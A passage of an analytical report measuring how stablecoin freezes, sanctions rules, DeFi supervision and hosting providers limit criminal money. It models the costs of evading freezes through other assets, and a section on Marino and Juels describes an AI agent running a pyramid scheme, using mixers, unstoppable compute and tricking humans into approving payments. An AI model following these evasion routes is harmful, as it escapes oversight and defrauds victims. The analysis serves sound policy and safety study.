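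The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposal could be read as expecting issuers to screen for sanctioned people, not only listed addresses, though it is unclear how an issuer could recognise them. OFAC treats a good compliance programme as a reason for leniency, so issuers have a strong incentive to buy tracing software and monitor transfers anyway. A criminal operation with no link to a sanctioned person or country would attract much less of this scrutiny, because issuers have no similar liability for ordinary theft.

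An OFAC sanctions listing is public, so it also warns the holder of a listed address, who can move the money before the issuer freezes it. Congress therefore told the Treasury to coordinate with issuers beforehand as well as it can, though the Treasury does not have to notify them.

### Which rules are final

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, published its main stablecoin rule on 21 October 2026. The rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management, among other areas, and takes effect on the same day as the GENIUS Act. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule that it will coordinate with the Treasury. The OCC (2026) has proposed a paragraph that would refer to the Treasury's rule.

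The Treasury does not appear to have finalized its April proposal for that rule by early December 2026, although the Act's one-year deadline for rules passed in July, as PYMNTS notes in *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026). Under the proposal, the rule would take effect 12 months after the Treasury issues it. Even if the Treasury issued it in December 2026, it would take effect about 11 months after the Act does.

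Issuers will still have to obey lawful orders during the gap, because that duty comes from the Act itself and does not depend on the Treasury's rule. American issuers already have to follow sanctions law, and those that count as money transmitters also have to report suspicious activity.

### Issuers outside the United States

Congress licenses only issuers formed in the United States, so it uses access to American customers to influence foreign issuers such as Tether. Exchanges and similar companies may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and does obey lawful orders. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Treasury proposed rules on the exchanges' own liability, which also raised questions about foreign coins.

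These restrictions do not apply to lawful direct transfers between two individuals, or to transactions through software that lets people hold their own coins. An American could still hold USDT in an unhosted wallet if Tether lost access to American exchanges. The threat works because Tether wants to keep that access, and it would have little effect on an issuer with no American business.

FATF's March 2026 report on stablecoins encourages countries to consider requiring issuers to be able to freeze or burn coins in the secondary market, and to check customers who redeem them. Each government has to write these duties into its own law.

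The European Union relies more on licensing. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires issuers of stablecoins tied to a single currency to be licensed as banks or electronic money institutions and to redeem coins at face value. MiCA does not explicitly require issuers to build a freeze function, but EU sanctions law requires companies to freeze the assets of sanctioned people. Circle has a MiCA licence. Tether did not seek one for USDT, and several large exchanges stopped offering the coin to EU customers.

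## How much criminal money do freezes stop?

By the best available comparison, freezes stopped about 1% of the criminal money that moved in stablecoins in 2025. They can stop a much larger share of a single large theft. When hackers took over $6 billion from Binance in October 2026, companies froze more than 40% of it within hours. But few thefts get such a fast response, and the money has often left an address by the time the stablecoin's issuer freezes it.

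### What Tether and Circle have frozen

Each freeze leaves a permanent record on the blockchain, so outsiders can count freezes without the issuer's help. The table compares BlockSec's count with those in AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, DailyCoin's *Inside Tether's Freeze Machine* and Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026). All four counts cover only Ethereum and Tron, which together carry about 97% of USDT.

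| Count | Coin | Period | Addresses | Money frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSec | USDT | 2025 | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |
| AMLBot | USDT | 2023–2025 | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
| AMLBot | USDC | 2023–2025 | 372 | $109 million |
| DailyCoin | USDT | November 2017 to June 2026 | 9,856 | $5.17 billion |
| Bitquery | USDT | November 2017 to 12 August 2026 | 11,045 | $5.85 billion |

The counts for Tether look reliable. Bitquery found 4,166 freezes in 2025, while BlockSec counted 4,163 frozen addresses and noted that Tether had frozen three of them more than once. Tether reported freezing a total of $4.4 billion by April 2026, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). The $344 million in the title was held at two addresses. After the Binance theft, Tether froze over $1.5 billion in one evening, more than in all of 2025. Adding this to Bitquery's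 count brings Tether's total since 2017 to more than $7.3 billion.

By AMLBot's count, Tether froze about 30 times as much money as Circle, at about 20 times as many addresses. (AMLBot gives the address ratio as more than 30 too, but its counts are 7,268 and 372, a ratio of 19.5.) AMLBot attributes the gap to the companies' different freezing policies. Part of the gap must also exist because there is far more USDT than USDC, and because the count leaves out Solana, where the Drift thieves got their USDC. Circle's $823 million freeze after the Binance theft was over seven times the total AMLBot counted for Circle in the three previous years.

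BlockSec found that Tether destroyed $698 million of frozen USDT in 2025, and compares this with the $1.26 billion frozen that year. But some of the destroyed tokens came from older freezes. In June 2025, for example, Tether destroyed $87 million at an address it had frozen in November 2023. Bitquery's figures for Tether's whole history show more clearly what happens to frozen money. Tether destroyed $1.43 billion, about a quarter of the total it had frozen, and released addresses that held about $750 million when it froze them. That leaves around $3.7 billion, or 63%, still frozen.

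### A rough comparison with all criminal money

Chainalysis put illicit crypto transactions in 2025 at $154 billion, 84% of them in stablecoins. Dividing the USDT that Tether froze that year by the stablecoin part gives about 1%:

154 × 0.84 ≈ 129

1.26 / 129 ≈ 0.01

The two numbers are not directly comparable because transaction volume can count the same money more than once. If a thief sends 100,000 USDT through five addresses that investigators have linked to crime, the volume may be 500,000, but only 100,000 tokens can be frozen. If each criminal dollar were counted four times on average (an invented figure), the real sum would be about $32 billion and freezes would have stopped about 4% of it.

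The ratio has other errors, some making it too high and others too low. The $129 billion covers every stablecoin on every blockchain, while the freezes cover one issuer on two blockchains. Adding Circle would barely change the result, since it froze only $109 million in three years. Some of the money Tether froze in 2025 came from earlier crimes, and some may not have been criminal. Chainalysis can count only the criminal addresses it knows about, so the true volume is probably higher than its estimate.

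Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in crypto in 2025. The frozen USDT equals about 1.5% of that sum, which also includes other crypto-assets. The exact share is uncertain, but only a very large error in these figures would raise it above a few percent.

### How much leaves before the freeze

A third of the addresses that Tether froze in 2025 were already empty, according to BlockSec. Freezing an empty address still traps any money that arrives later. Bitquery found that people, perhaps including fraud victims, had paid $918 million into addresses after Tether froze them.

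To see how much money freezes miss, Bitquery measured the time between an address's first incoming payment and its freeze, and what share of all the money the address had received was gone by then.

| Time from first payment to freeze | Money already gone, Ethereum | Money already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| More than 180 days | 88% | 99% |

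Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on how quickly it acts, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim. An address in use for a year will have sent most of its money elsewhere whether or not a freeze was coming. The delay is also measured from the address's first payment, which may come long before the crime. If a thief used an old address and Tether froze it the day after the theft, the freeze would still count as slow.

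The first row is less open to these objections, and it shows that much of the money leaves within days, but only about one in five freezes in 2026 came within a week of an address's first payment. Results also vary a lot between addresses. On Ethereum, the median frozen address had sent nothing on, while ten very busy addresses received 29% of all the money and passed on over 97% of what they received. A freeze would therefore probably catch either nearly all or nearly none of the money in the running example.

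A later freeze may catch money that escaped an earlier one. Bitquery followed the money that left addresses Tether had frozen within a week, and found that $629 million of it went to addresses that Tether froze later. That was 2.4 times the amount that reached all the exchanges Bitquery could identify.

Tether's delays seem to come mainly from finding the right addresses. It has frozen all 180 Ethereum and Tron addresses on OFAC's sanctions list, so it acts reliably when a government gives it an address. But Tether's own process also causes some of the delay. BlockSec reports that more than $78 million in illicit USDT left addresses on Tron between the two approvals that a freeze needs.

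### Two thefts in 2026

*Circle Had 6 Hours to Freeze $285M in Stolen USDC* (Noda, 2026) reports that the Drift theft took 12 minutes, but the hackers then needed six hours to move the stolen USDC between blockchains while Circle waited for an order. Fortune reports that Tether, Circle's main competitor, later put up $127.5 million in loans and grants for Drift, which suggests that rescuing victims can also be good business for Tether.

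ZachXBT, an investigator who traces stolen crypto, accuses Circle of missing other chances to freeze money. According to a summary of ZachXBT's list on the website index.vn, Circle had 30 to 45 minutes to freeze about $45 million in USDC taken in the 2022 theft from Nomad, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. ZachXBT also says that Circle took four and a half months longer than other issuers to freeze addresses linked to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. The list contains only cases that ZachXBT considers failures, so it does not show how often Circle acts too late.

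The Binance theft on 29 October 2026 went very differently. The table combines the times in Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) with those from TRM Labs in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The hackers begin emptying Binance's wallets and take most of the money in about 20 minutes |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a security researcher outside Binance, contacts Tether |
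| 21:01 | Tether freezes $971 million in USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes $823 million in USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance tells the public about a "potential security issue" |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes $40.5 million in RLUSD, its own stablecoin |

The first freeze came 56 minutes after the theft began. Even with an expert watching, it took 33 minutes to notice the theft and alert Tether, which then took another 23 minutes to act.

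Ripple's freeze shows how much thieves can sell in another hour. By then they had sold $48 million of RLUSD, more than Ripple managed to freeze. Tether stopped a larger share. TRM Labs counted about $1.77 billion in frozen USDT, while the thieves sold $325 million in USDT for another asset and put $360 million into lending services. If these amounts do not overlap, Tether stopped about 72% of the stolen USDT.

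Companies froze about $2.7 billion (42%) of the $6.36 billion stolen from Binance within four and a half hours. Novaknown compares this with the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, where the share was about 3%, and attributes the difference more to what the thieves took than to the speed of the response. Nearly all the money stolen from Bybit was in ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, while the Binance hackers took large amounts of stablecoins, which issuers can freeze.

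Few victims could expect issuers to act as quickly, since both the US government and Binance asked them to, according to Weeks and Kharif (2026) in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*. Binance has not confirmed how much of the frozen money it has got back, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

The case also shows how fast ordinary scripts can move money. Elliptic, which traces blockchain payments, found that the thieves used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains in less than four days. On Tron, they made up to 1,300 transactions an hour. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) quotes Elliptic's Tom Robinson, who called the laundering "clearly automated" but saw no evidence of an AI agent making decisions. The transfers came at regular intervals and in fixed amounts, and the software retried the ones that failed.

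### The running example as a race

The operation in the running example has 100,000 USDT at one address. Suppose its victim reports the theft and Tether freezes that address. The freeze works only if it arrives before the operation moves the money. If the operation moves everything at random times, once every m hours on average, the chance that the money is still there after a delay of d hours is

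e^(−d/m)

where e is about 2.718. The table gives the chance for three delays, counted from the operation's first hour with the money.

| Average time between moves | Freeze after 1 hour | Freeze after 1 day | Freeze after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99.9% | 97% | 79% |
| 1 day | 96% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 37% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

An operation that leaves its savings in one place will probably lose them, even if the victim takes a week to report the theft. Paying bills of 2,000 dollars a month does not help it much, because most of the money stays where it was. An operation that moves all its money once a day almost always keeps it if the victim reports the theft after a week, but not if the victim reports it after an hour.

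Real thieves do not move at random, and they tend to hurry at the start, so the table probably flatters the issuer when the delay is short. It also assumes that the issuer knows only the first address. Tracing software can follow tokens on a public ledger to wherever they are now, which restarts the race at each new address. If Tether always needed 23 minutes to freeze an address once it had a report, as it did with Binance, an operation that moved every hour would have about a 68% chance of being caught at any one address:

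e^(−23/60) ≈ 0.68

Tether would then have several chances to freeze the money instead of one. Splitting it among many addresses would make this harder, since each address needs its own freeze. But Tether can freeze hundreds of addresses in a day. In July 2025, it froze 796 at once, which held an average of about $2,500 each.

Automatic monitoring could shorten the time it takes to notice a theft. An exchange's software could alert issuers as soon as its wallets start emptying in an unusual way, which might have saved most of the 33 minutes in the Binance case. Monitoring would help private victims much less, because a single transfer of 100,000 USDT between two unhosted wallets looks like many honest payments, and there would be no grounds to stop it until somebody reports a crime.

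Issuers could also act faster once they have a report. Tether could collect both officials' approvals privately and put them on the ledger together, so that the holder gets no warning. In 2025, 2% of its freezes fell on a Sunday, compared with 22% on a Saturday. BlockSec thinks Tether may process requests in batches, which would leave some reports waiting while criminals moved the money.

### When the issuer freezes the wrong person

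Freezing money sooner means acting on less evidence. In June 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Did Tether just freeze $72M in USDT*, Tether reportedly froze about $72 million of the $120 million sent to a Tron address. The other $48 million may have moved before the freeze. Nobody had publicly linked the money to a hack or identified its owner. The freeze may have stopped a launderer who still held more than half of the money, or it may have locked up an innocent person's savings.

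Freezes can also lock people out of their money because of someone else's crime. Daodu warns that anyone who buys stablecoins directly from a stranger may receive stolen ones, and the issuer can then freeze the buyer's address along with the thief's. ZachXBT says that Circle froze 16 wallets belonging to legitimate businesses. Circle usually waits for an order from an authority before freezing a wallet. If it did so here, waiting did not prevent the mistake.

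By August 2026, Tether had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses it had frozen, or about 12%, according to Bitquery's data. This gives some idea of how often Tether freezes addresses wrongly. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026) says that Tether has ever removed just 3.6% of addresses from its list, but this appears to be BlockSec's figure for addresses that Tether both froze and released during 2025.

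Bitquery regards the released addresses as mistakes because companies that label criminal addresses had flagged only four of them. About 68 would have had a label if labels were as common among them as among addresses that are still frozen, which is good evidence that the two groups differ. But about 95% of the addresses that are still frozen have no label either, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a particular holder is innocent. Tether may also be less willing to release an address with a criminal label, even if the label is wrong. Some releases may have settled a dispute or let a holder return money, so 12% is not a reliable error rate. It also leaves out innocent holders whose addresses are still frozen.

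Circle has reversed 27.6% of its freezes on Ethereum, compared with 11.3% for Tether. Circle's higher rate could mean that it makes more mistakes or that it corrects them more readily, so the comparison does not show which company's approach is better for honest holders.

Getting money back can take a long time. Among the addresses Tether released, the median wait was 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. BlockSec's median of 18 days is shorter because it includes only addresses that Tether froze and released in the same year, which leaves out longer waits. The Ethereum median may depend heavily on 24 March 2025, when Tether released 95 Ethereum addresses, more than a quarter of all its releases on that blockchain. Tether did not explain why, and those addresses and one Tron address together held only $34,160.

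Tether publishes no appeal procedure and, according to DailyCoin, releases frozen money only when law enforcement allows it. Some customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether had charged a fee to return their tokens. Such costs matter most to people with small sums, for whom a lawyer may cost more than the money itself.

These waits weaken the case for freezing first. In the previous section's example, a two-week freeze of 100,000 dollars was worthwhile if there was more than a 0.2% chance that the money was stolen. At the median Ethereum wait of 386 days, the lost interest, still at 5% a year, rises from 192 to about 5,290 dollars, and the chance has to exceed about 5%:

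p × 100,000 > (1 − p) × 5,290

One chance in 20 is still a low threshold. A report from a verified police force would usually meet it, but an alert from monitoring software might not.

### Short holds

A freeze that expires unless an authority confirms it could last as little as a day. On the 100,000 dollars in the example, a one-day freeze would cost an innocent holder about 14 dollars in interest, almost 400 times less than the median Ethereum freeze would, so an issuer could act on weaker evidence.

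Suppose that the authorities manage to confirm only one theft in ten within a day. The expected benefit of holding stolen money then falls from 100,000 to 10,000 dollars, and the hold is worthwhile when

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 14

which holds for any chance of theft above about 0.14%, or one in 700. Short holds look worthwhile even if most of them end without an answer. Interest is only part of the cost, however, as it is for longer freezes. At one theft in 700, the issuer would also hold up 699 honest payments for each stolen one, and many customers would probably move to a coin that did not do this.

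Exchanges know whom to ask about the money, so they can place short holds more easily than issuers can. The USDT and USDC functions for freezing an address also have no timer, so the issuer would have to lift each hold with a second transaction or change the code.

In the running example, a one-day hold on its own would only delay the operation's 200-dollar payment to its hosting company by a day. The hold would matter only if the victim had noticed the theft and the police could confirm it before the day was over.

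## What happens when the money moves into assets nobody can freeze?

Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether, because no company issues them. Moving stolen money into these assets prevents Tether and Circle from freezing it, but exposes the holder to price swings and makes bills harder to pay. Well-organised groups can cope with these problems. After the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, the thieves moved most of the money through ether and bitcoin, and companies froze less than 4% of it.

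### Is an agent with crypto unstoppable?

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that an AI agent with crypto could do harm that nobody can prevent. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme that runs as a smart contract. They attribute this danger to properties of blockchains that ordinary money lacks.

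Banks can halt a payment or freeze an account when a government tells them to. Nobody can do this with bitcoin or ether, but the issuers of USDT and USDC can freeze funds. Marino and Juels write that nobody can do so on a blockchain, though they later acknowledge that funds in the major stablecoins can be frozen selectively. They also accept that governments have some control over on-ramps, off-ramps and hosted wallets, but they expect agents to get around it by using exchanges with poor checks, hiding the trail with mixers, or paying suppliers directly in stablecoins. If an agent pays in USDT or USDC to avoid an exchange, however, the issuer can still freeze the money.

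Marino and Juels also argue that nobody can undo what happens on a blockchain, so a fraudulent contract could keep attracting victims long after its creator had stopped running. They mention two exceptions. Programmers can build an "escape hatch" into a contract, and Ethereum's users have rewritten its ledger at least once. Neither offers much protection against crime, because a criminal has no reason to build in an escape hatch and rewriting a ledger takes the agreement of a large part of the network. Tether's power to destroy and reissue tokens is a more practical remedy.

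Blockchain addresses don't include names, so investigators may struggle to link a scheme to the agent behind it, or to tell an agent from a person. This part of the argument is convincing, but an issuer needs only an address to freeze money, so the lack of names protects the owner from arrest more than it protects the funds.

Finally, a smart contract can pay a supplier automatically once its conditions are met, which could help an agent hire people who would not otherwise trust it. The contract can confirm that a token has arrived, but it needs an outside source to report whether someone has done a job in the physical world.

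The argument therefore covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. An agent could keep its money in assets without an issuer, but like the "unstoppable" agents in IC3's warning, it would also need computers that nobody can switch off. Marino and Juels point to projects that run agents on decentralised networks, which might provide such computers.

Marino and Juels suggest that stablecoin issuers could ask for proof of human approval, such as a biometric check in a phone app, before an unusual payment goes through. A criminal who owns the software could approve the payment. The check would be a bigger obstacle for software without an owner, although Marino and Juels note that the software might trick a person into approving.

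### What the alternatives cost

A criminal who gives up USDT for a coin that nobody can freeze also gives up some of its stable price and ready market.

| Asset | Who could freeze it | Price | Selling a large amount | Paying bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin and ether | Nobody | Can swing widely | Easy | Some suppliers accept them |
| DAI | Nobody directly, but issuers can freeze some of the coins that back it | Usually close to one dollar | Harder than with USDT | Few suppliers accept it |
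| Wrapped copy of a stablecoin | The issuer can freeze the originals; some copies have their own administrator | Close to one dollar while the originals are safe | Often hard | Few suppliers accept it |

Bitcoin and ether each lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022. If the operation in the running example had converted its 100,000 dollars just before a fall like that, it would have had about 33,000 left, enough to pay its bills for less than 17 months instead of 50. The price could also rise, but a fall would hurt an operation with fixed monthly costs more than someone who can wait for a recovery.

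DAI tracks the dollar without a company that holds dollars in a bank. Users lock up other assets in a smart contract to receive DAI, and the coin's code has no freeze function. But DAI has relied heavily on USDC as backing. In March 2023, USDC briefly fell below a dollar after a bank holding some of the reserves of Circle, its issuer, failed, and DAI fell with it to about 90 cents. Circle could also freeze the USDC behind DAI, but this would hurt every DAI holder to reach a few criminals.

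A wrapped token is a copy of a token from another blockchain, issued by a service called a bridge, which locks up the original. The original token's issuer sees all the locked tokens at the bridge's address, so freezing them would leave everyone who holds a copy unable to redeem it. CoinGeek's *FATF warns stablecoin P2P transfer risks, urges global rules* reports FATF's concern that issuers may struggle to control activity across blockchains. Holders of a copy also depend on the bridge's security. In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi service, by exploiting a bridge that relied on a single verifier.

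Thin markets add another cost. On many decentralised exchanges, a smart contract holds a pool of two coins and sets the price from the amounts in it. A common design keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

x × y = k

Suppose a pool holds a million each of two dollar coins, and a seller adds 100,000 of one. The pool must then hold about 909,091 of the other, so the seller receives 90,909 and loses about 9%. In a pool with 100 million of each coin, the same seller would lose about 0.1%. Pools designed for stablecoins often use other formulas that reduce the loss, but a large sale in a small pool is still expensive.

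The operation would also have to convert some of its savings back into a coin that its suppliers accept. If it kept its savings in ether and bought 2,000 USDC each month, Circle could freeze at most the money for one month's bills instead of all 100,000 dollars. Each purchase would still appear on the public ledger, and investigators could trace the coins to the supplier.

### Huione's own dollar

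Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Phnom Penh, began as a currency exchange and expanded into payments, crypto trading and a marketplace for criminal services. FinCEN found that it laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. According to FATF, a stablecoin issuer froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione, and Huione then launched its own dollar stablecoin.

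The new coin, USDH, ran on several public blockchains and on one of Huione's own. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) says that Huione presented USDH as a coin that nobody could freeze. Chambers' *Section 311 Action Against Huione Group* quotes Huione's promise of "higher financial autonomy". FATF sees a direct link between the freeze and the new coin. The timing fits, but Huione would have had a reason to launch a coin anyway, because an issuer can earn interest on the reserves.

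A coin without a freeze function still depends on its issuer. Anyone holding USDH needed Huione to stay in business and pay a dollar for each token. FinCEN proposed cutting Huione off from American banks in May 2025 and issued the final rule in October. Since 17 November 2025, the rule has barred American financial institutions from holding a correspondent account for Huione, the kind of account a foreign institution uses to make payments in the United States. It also requires them to check that other foreign banks are not passing on Huione's transactions.

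Huione changed its name and kept operating. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) reports that H-Pay, a company with a new Cambodian licence, took over the offices of Huione's payment business. By November 2025, H-Pay signs had replaced Huione's at the headquarters. After Telegram reportedly banned the group's marketplace, Huione directed customers to Tudou Guarantee, a similar marketplace. Huione had announced in December 2024 that it was buying a stake in Tudou.

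The move did not protect customers. In December 2025, after a run on H-Pay, a note to depositors on its headquarters door described a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". Tether freezes particular addresses, but trouble at a small issuer or payment firm can leave all of its customers unable to withdraw their money.

It is hard to say how much of this damage American action caused, because Cambodia had already revoked the payment business's licence by March 2025, before FinCEN made its proposal. In June 2026, FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay and any "successor entity", to stop the group from escaping it by changing its name again.

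### The Bybit theft

At least $37 million of the money that Huione laundered came from North Korean thefts, according to FinCEN. DL News' *US cuts off Huione over $4bn crypto laundering, North Korea ties* links that money to the Lazarus Group, the hackers who also stole nearly $1.46 billion from Bybit.

Most of what the thieves took from Bybit was ether. The rest was tokens that represented ether on deposit with other services, and they quickly exchanged some of these for ordinary ether. The team behind one such token recovered about $43 million worth because withdrawals took several hours, but nobody could recover the ether itself this way.

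Over the following weeks, the thieves spread the money across many thousands of addresses and converted most of the ether into bitcoin. Much of it went through THORChain, a service that swaps assets between blockchains without checking customers. A few of the people who run its computers voted to halt trading in ether, but others overturned the vote.

In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% of the stolen money was still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced, and under 4% was frozen. Investigators could see where most of the money was but could not freeze it. The ledger may still help later, since an exchange that recognises the coins can freeze them, but the thieves can wait for years or look for a buyer who does not check where the coins came from.

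More than a year later, the KelpDAO thieves also used THORChain. About $75 million of the stolen $292 million was frozen, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026). That is about 26%, much more than in the Bybit case but less than the 42% in the Binance theft.

### Why most criminals still use stablecoins

Stablecoins' share of illicit transactions appears to have risen, which suggests that freezes are not driving most criminals away. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, used tracing companies' figures to put the share at about 63% for 2024. Chainalysis estimated 84% for 2025. Some of the increase probably comes from A7A5, a rouble stablecoin used in sanctioned Russian trade, whose issuer is outside the reach of Western courts. That would also be displacement, but to a different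 issuer rather than to a coin with no issuer.

Freezes may be too rare to justify the cost of switching. If they take about 1% of criminal money, someone holding 100,000 USDT would lose 1,000 dollars on average, while selling that amount in the small pool described above would cost 9,000 dollars. If freezes took 10%, the average loss would rise to 10,000 dollars, and more criminals would switch. Faster freezing would therefore stop more money at first, then lose some of its effect as criminals adapted.

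Hackers who steal a billion dollars have reason to move it into bitcoin or ether, because they can expect stablecoin issuers to look for it within hours and the bitcoin and ether markets are large enough to absorb much of it. Scammers have more reason to stay with USDT, because they usually need a coin that victims can buy easily and that keeps its value.

### What authorities can act on in DeFi

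Someone who swaps USDT for ether through a smart contract may never deal with a company that checks customers. FATF's rules for crypto businesses apply to anyone who controls a DeFi service or has sufficient influence over it, but not to the software itself. FATF calls a service truly decentralised only if nobody has that control or influence.

Many services that call themselves decentralised fail this test. A small group may hold most of the votes, collect the fees, or be able to change the code. In the United States, the company bZeroX handed its trading software to an online collective called Ooki DAO, whose members voted on how to run it. The founders advertised this as a way to avoid regulation, but they kept much of their influence through votes. In June 2023 a federal judge ruled that the collective counted as a person under commodity trading law and ordered it to pay over $643,000.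 Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so the ruling is a weak precedent.

Websites are easier to police. Most people use DeFi through a website or an app, whose operator can screen addresses and refuse those linked to crime. But FATF says that users can bypass the website because anyone can use the underlying smart contracts directly. Software needs a graphical interface less than a person does, so website screening would probably stop more human criminals than agents.

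Some administrators hold keys that can pause a contract or freeze part of a service in an emergency. FATF advises police to find these people in advance so they can act quickly during a theft. The keys can also help thieves. The hackers who robbed Drift tricked its key holders into approving transactions ahead of time, which helped them take control and drain the money.

FATF estimates that stablecoins make up 90% of the crypto-assets in DeFi, which gives their issuers considerable power to freeze funds there. But a pool holds many users' coins at one address. To freeze 100,000 stolen USDT in a pool with 50 million USDT, Tether would have to freeze the other 49.9 million too. It could still freeze the thief's address before the deposit or after a withdrawal in USDT.

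Governments can also prosecute the people who build and promote these services. The founders of Samourai Wallet, a mixer that handled over $237 million in criminal transactions, received prison sentences of five and four years in November 2025. They had advertised it to criminals on a darknet forum. Although the service was designed to hide payments, it used a server in Iceland, where authorities obtained transaction data that proved critical to the case.

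### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum whose main contracts nobody can change, even the people who wrote them. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on its sanctions list, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Several users sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can own or control are not property it can block. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

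Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors could seek a retrial on those two charges, and Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction.

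None of these cases shut down the contracts, which anyone can still use. Prosecution may deter other developers from building similar services or lead them to add controls. It may also deter developers who write privacy software for honest users, who have good reasons not to show strangers their entire payment history.

### How few governments supervise DeFi

FATF's 2026 survey asked governments how they apply its rules to DeFi, and 142 jurisdictions answered.

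| What jurisdictions reported | Number | Share of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Have assessed the risks of DeFi | 26 | 18% |
| Have found no DeFi service that counts as a VASP | 132 | 93% |
| Require such services to get a licence or register | 4 | 3% |
| Have licensed or registered one | 2 | 1% |
| Have taken enforcement action against one | 1 | 1% |

In its announcement of the DeFi report, FATF (2026) says the 132 countries have not implemented its standards for DeFi. That is harsher than the survey supports, because some of these countries may have no DeFi service to regulate. But most have not assessed the risks, so they have little basis for knowing whether they do.

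The 20 largest DeFi services account for over 70% of the sector, so a few well-equipped governments could cover most of it if they could identify who controls these services. Launderers could still use the rest, though its smaller pools would often cost them more.

### Scoring coins by their history

In *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (2025), Aldasoro, Frost and three co-authors, all BIS economists, propose using the public ledger to keep criminal money out of banks. Crypto would get a score from 0 to 100 based on the wallets it has passed through. Money from approved wallets would score close to 100, and money from wallets linked to crime would score close to 0. Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers would refuse to convert anything that scored below a threshold set by each government.

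Exchanges already use tracing software in a similar way, but each decides for itself what to accept. The proposal would replace those private judgements with a rule. It could also work for money held in bitcoin and ether, because it only requires someone to refuse to buy a coin and doesn't need an issuer to freeze it.

The strictest version would accept only coins that had always been held in wallets whose owners had completed identity checks. To hold money it could cash out, software would then need the identity of someone who had passed them, but every honest user of an unhosted wallet would have to complete the checks too. A looser version would refuse only coins linked to known criminal addresses. It would be easier to introduce but would miss any address that investigators had not yet identified.

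Scoring works better for bitcoin than for stablecoins. Bitcoin's ledger records each payment as a separate amount that investigators can follow back to its origin. Stablecoins in the same wallet are indistinguishable, so the score has to cover the whole wallet. Aldasoro and colleagues do not fix a formula, but a simple one would use the share of clean money:

score = 100 × clean money / all money in the wallet

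If someone combined 100,000 stolen USDT with 300,000 clean USDT in one wallet, the wallet would score 75. A threshold of 80 would block all 400,000, while a threshold of 70 would let all of it through, including the stolen part. An honest person's score could also fall because anyone can send stolen tokens to a public address.

Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that criminals might respond, for example by using mule wallets, dormant wallets, mixers, or unregulated exchanges that move money between customers on their private books. They suggest counting such behaviour against a wallet's score. They also recognise that people may receive tainted coins in good faith, but argue that buyers could reasonably take responsibility for checking coins if doing so became cheap and easy. This seems fair for an exchange, but less so for someone who is paid wages in USDT and may not know that a score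 exists.

An operation that never cashes out could ignore the off-ramps. Aldasoro and colleagues expect the scores to affect it anyway, because suppliers would be reluctant to accept coins they could not convert, and tainted coins would sell at a discount. At a hypothetical discount of 30%, the 100,000 dollars in the running example would buy only 70,000 dollars' worth of computing and AI, enough for 35 months instead of 50.

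## What can cloud and hosting companies see, and what happens when they cut a customer off?

A cloud or hosting company usually knows who pays for a server, where the customer logs in from and how much computing power the server uses. It does not normally look at the programs and data on it, so it often learns about a crime only when somebody complains. It can then switch the server off in minutes, but the customer can usually rent another one elsewhere. In 2024 the US government proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. It does not appear to have adopted them, and its newer rules concern Chinese access to AI chips rather than crime.

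### What a hosting company knows about a customer

The operation in the running example rents a server for 200 dollars a month. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the hosting company owns and maintains the machine, and the customer decides what software to run on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes what data such companies collect, based on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers.

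| Information | Examples | Does the company have it? | Can the customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the customer | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses used to log in | Yes | Much of it |
| For billing | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| About the data centre | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the software would probably run more slowly |
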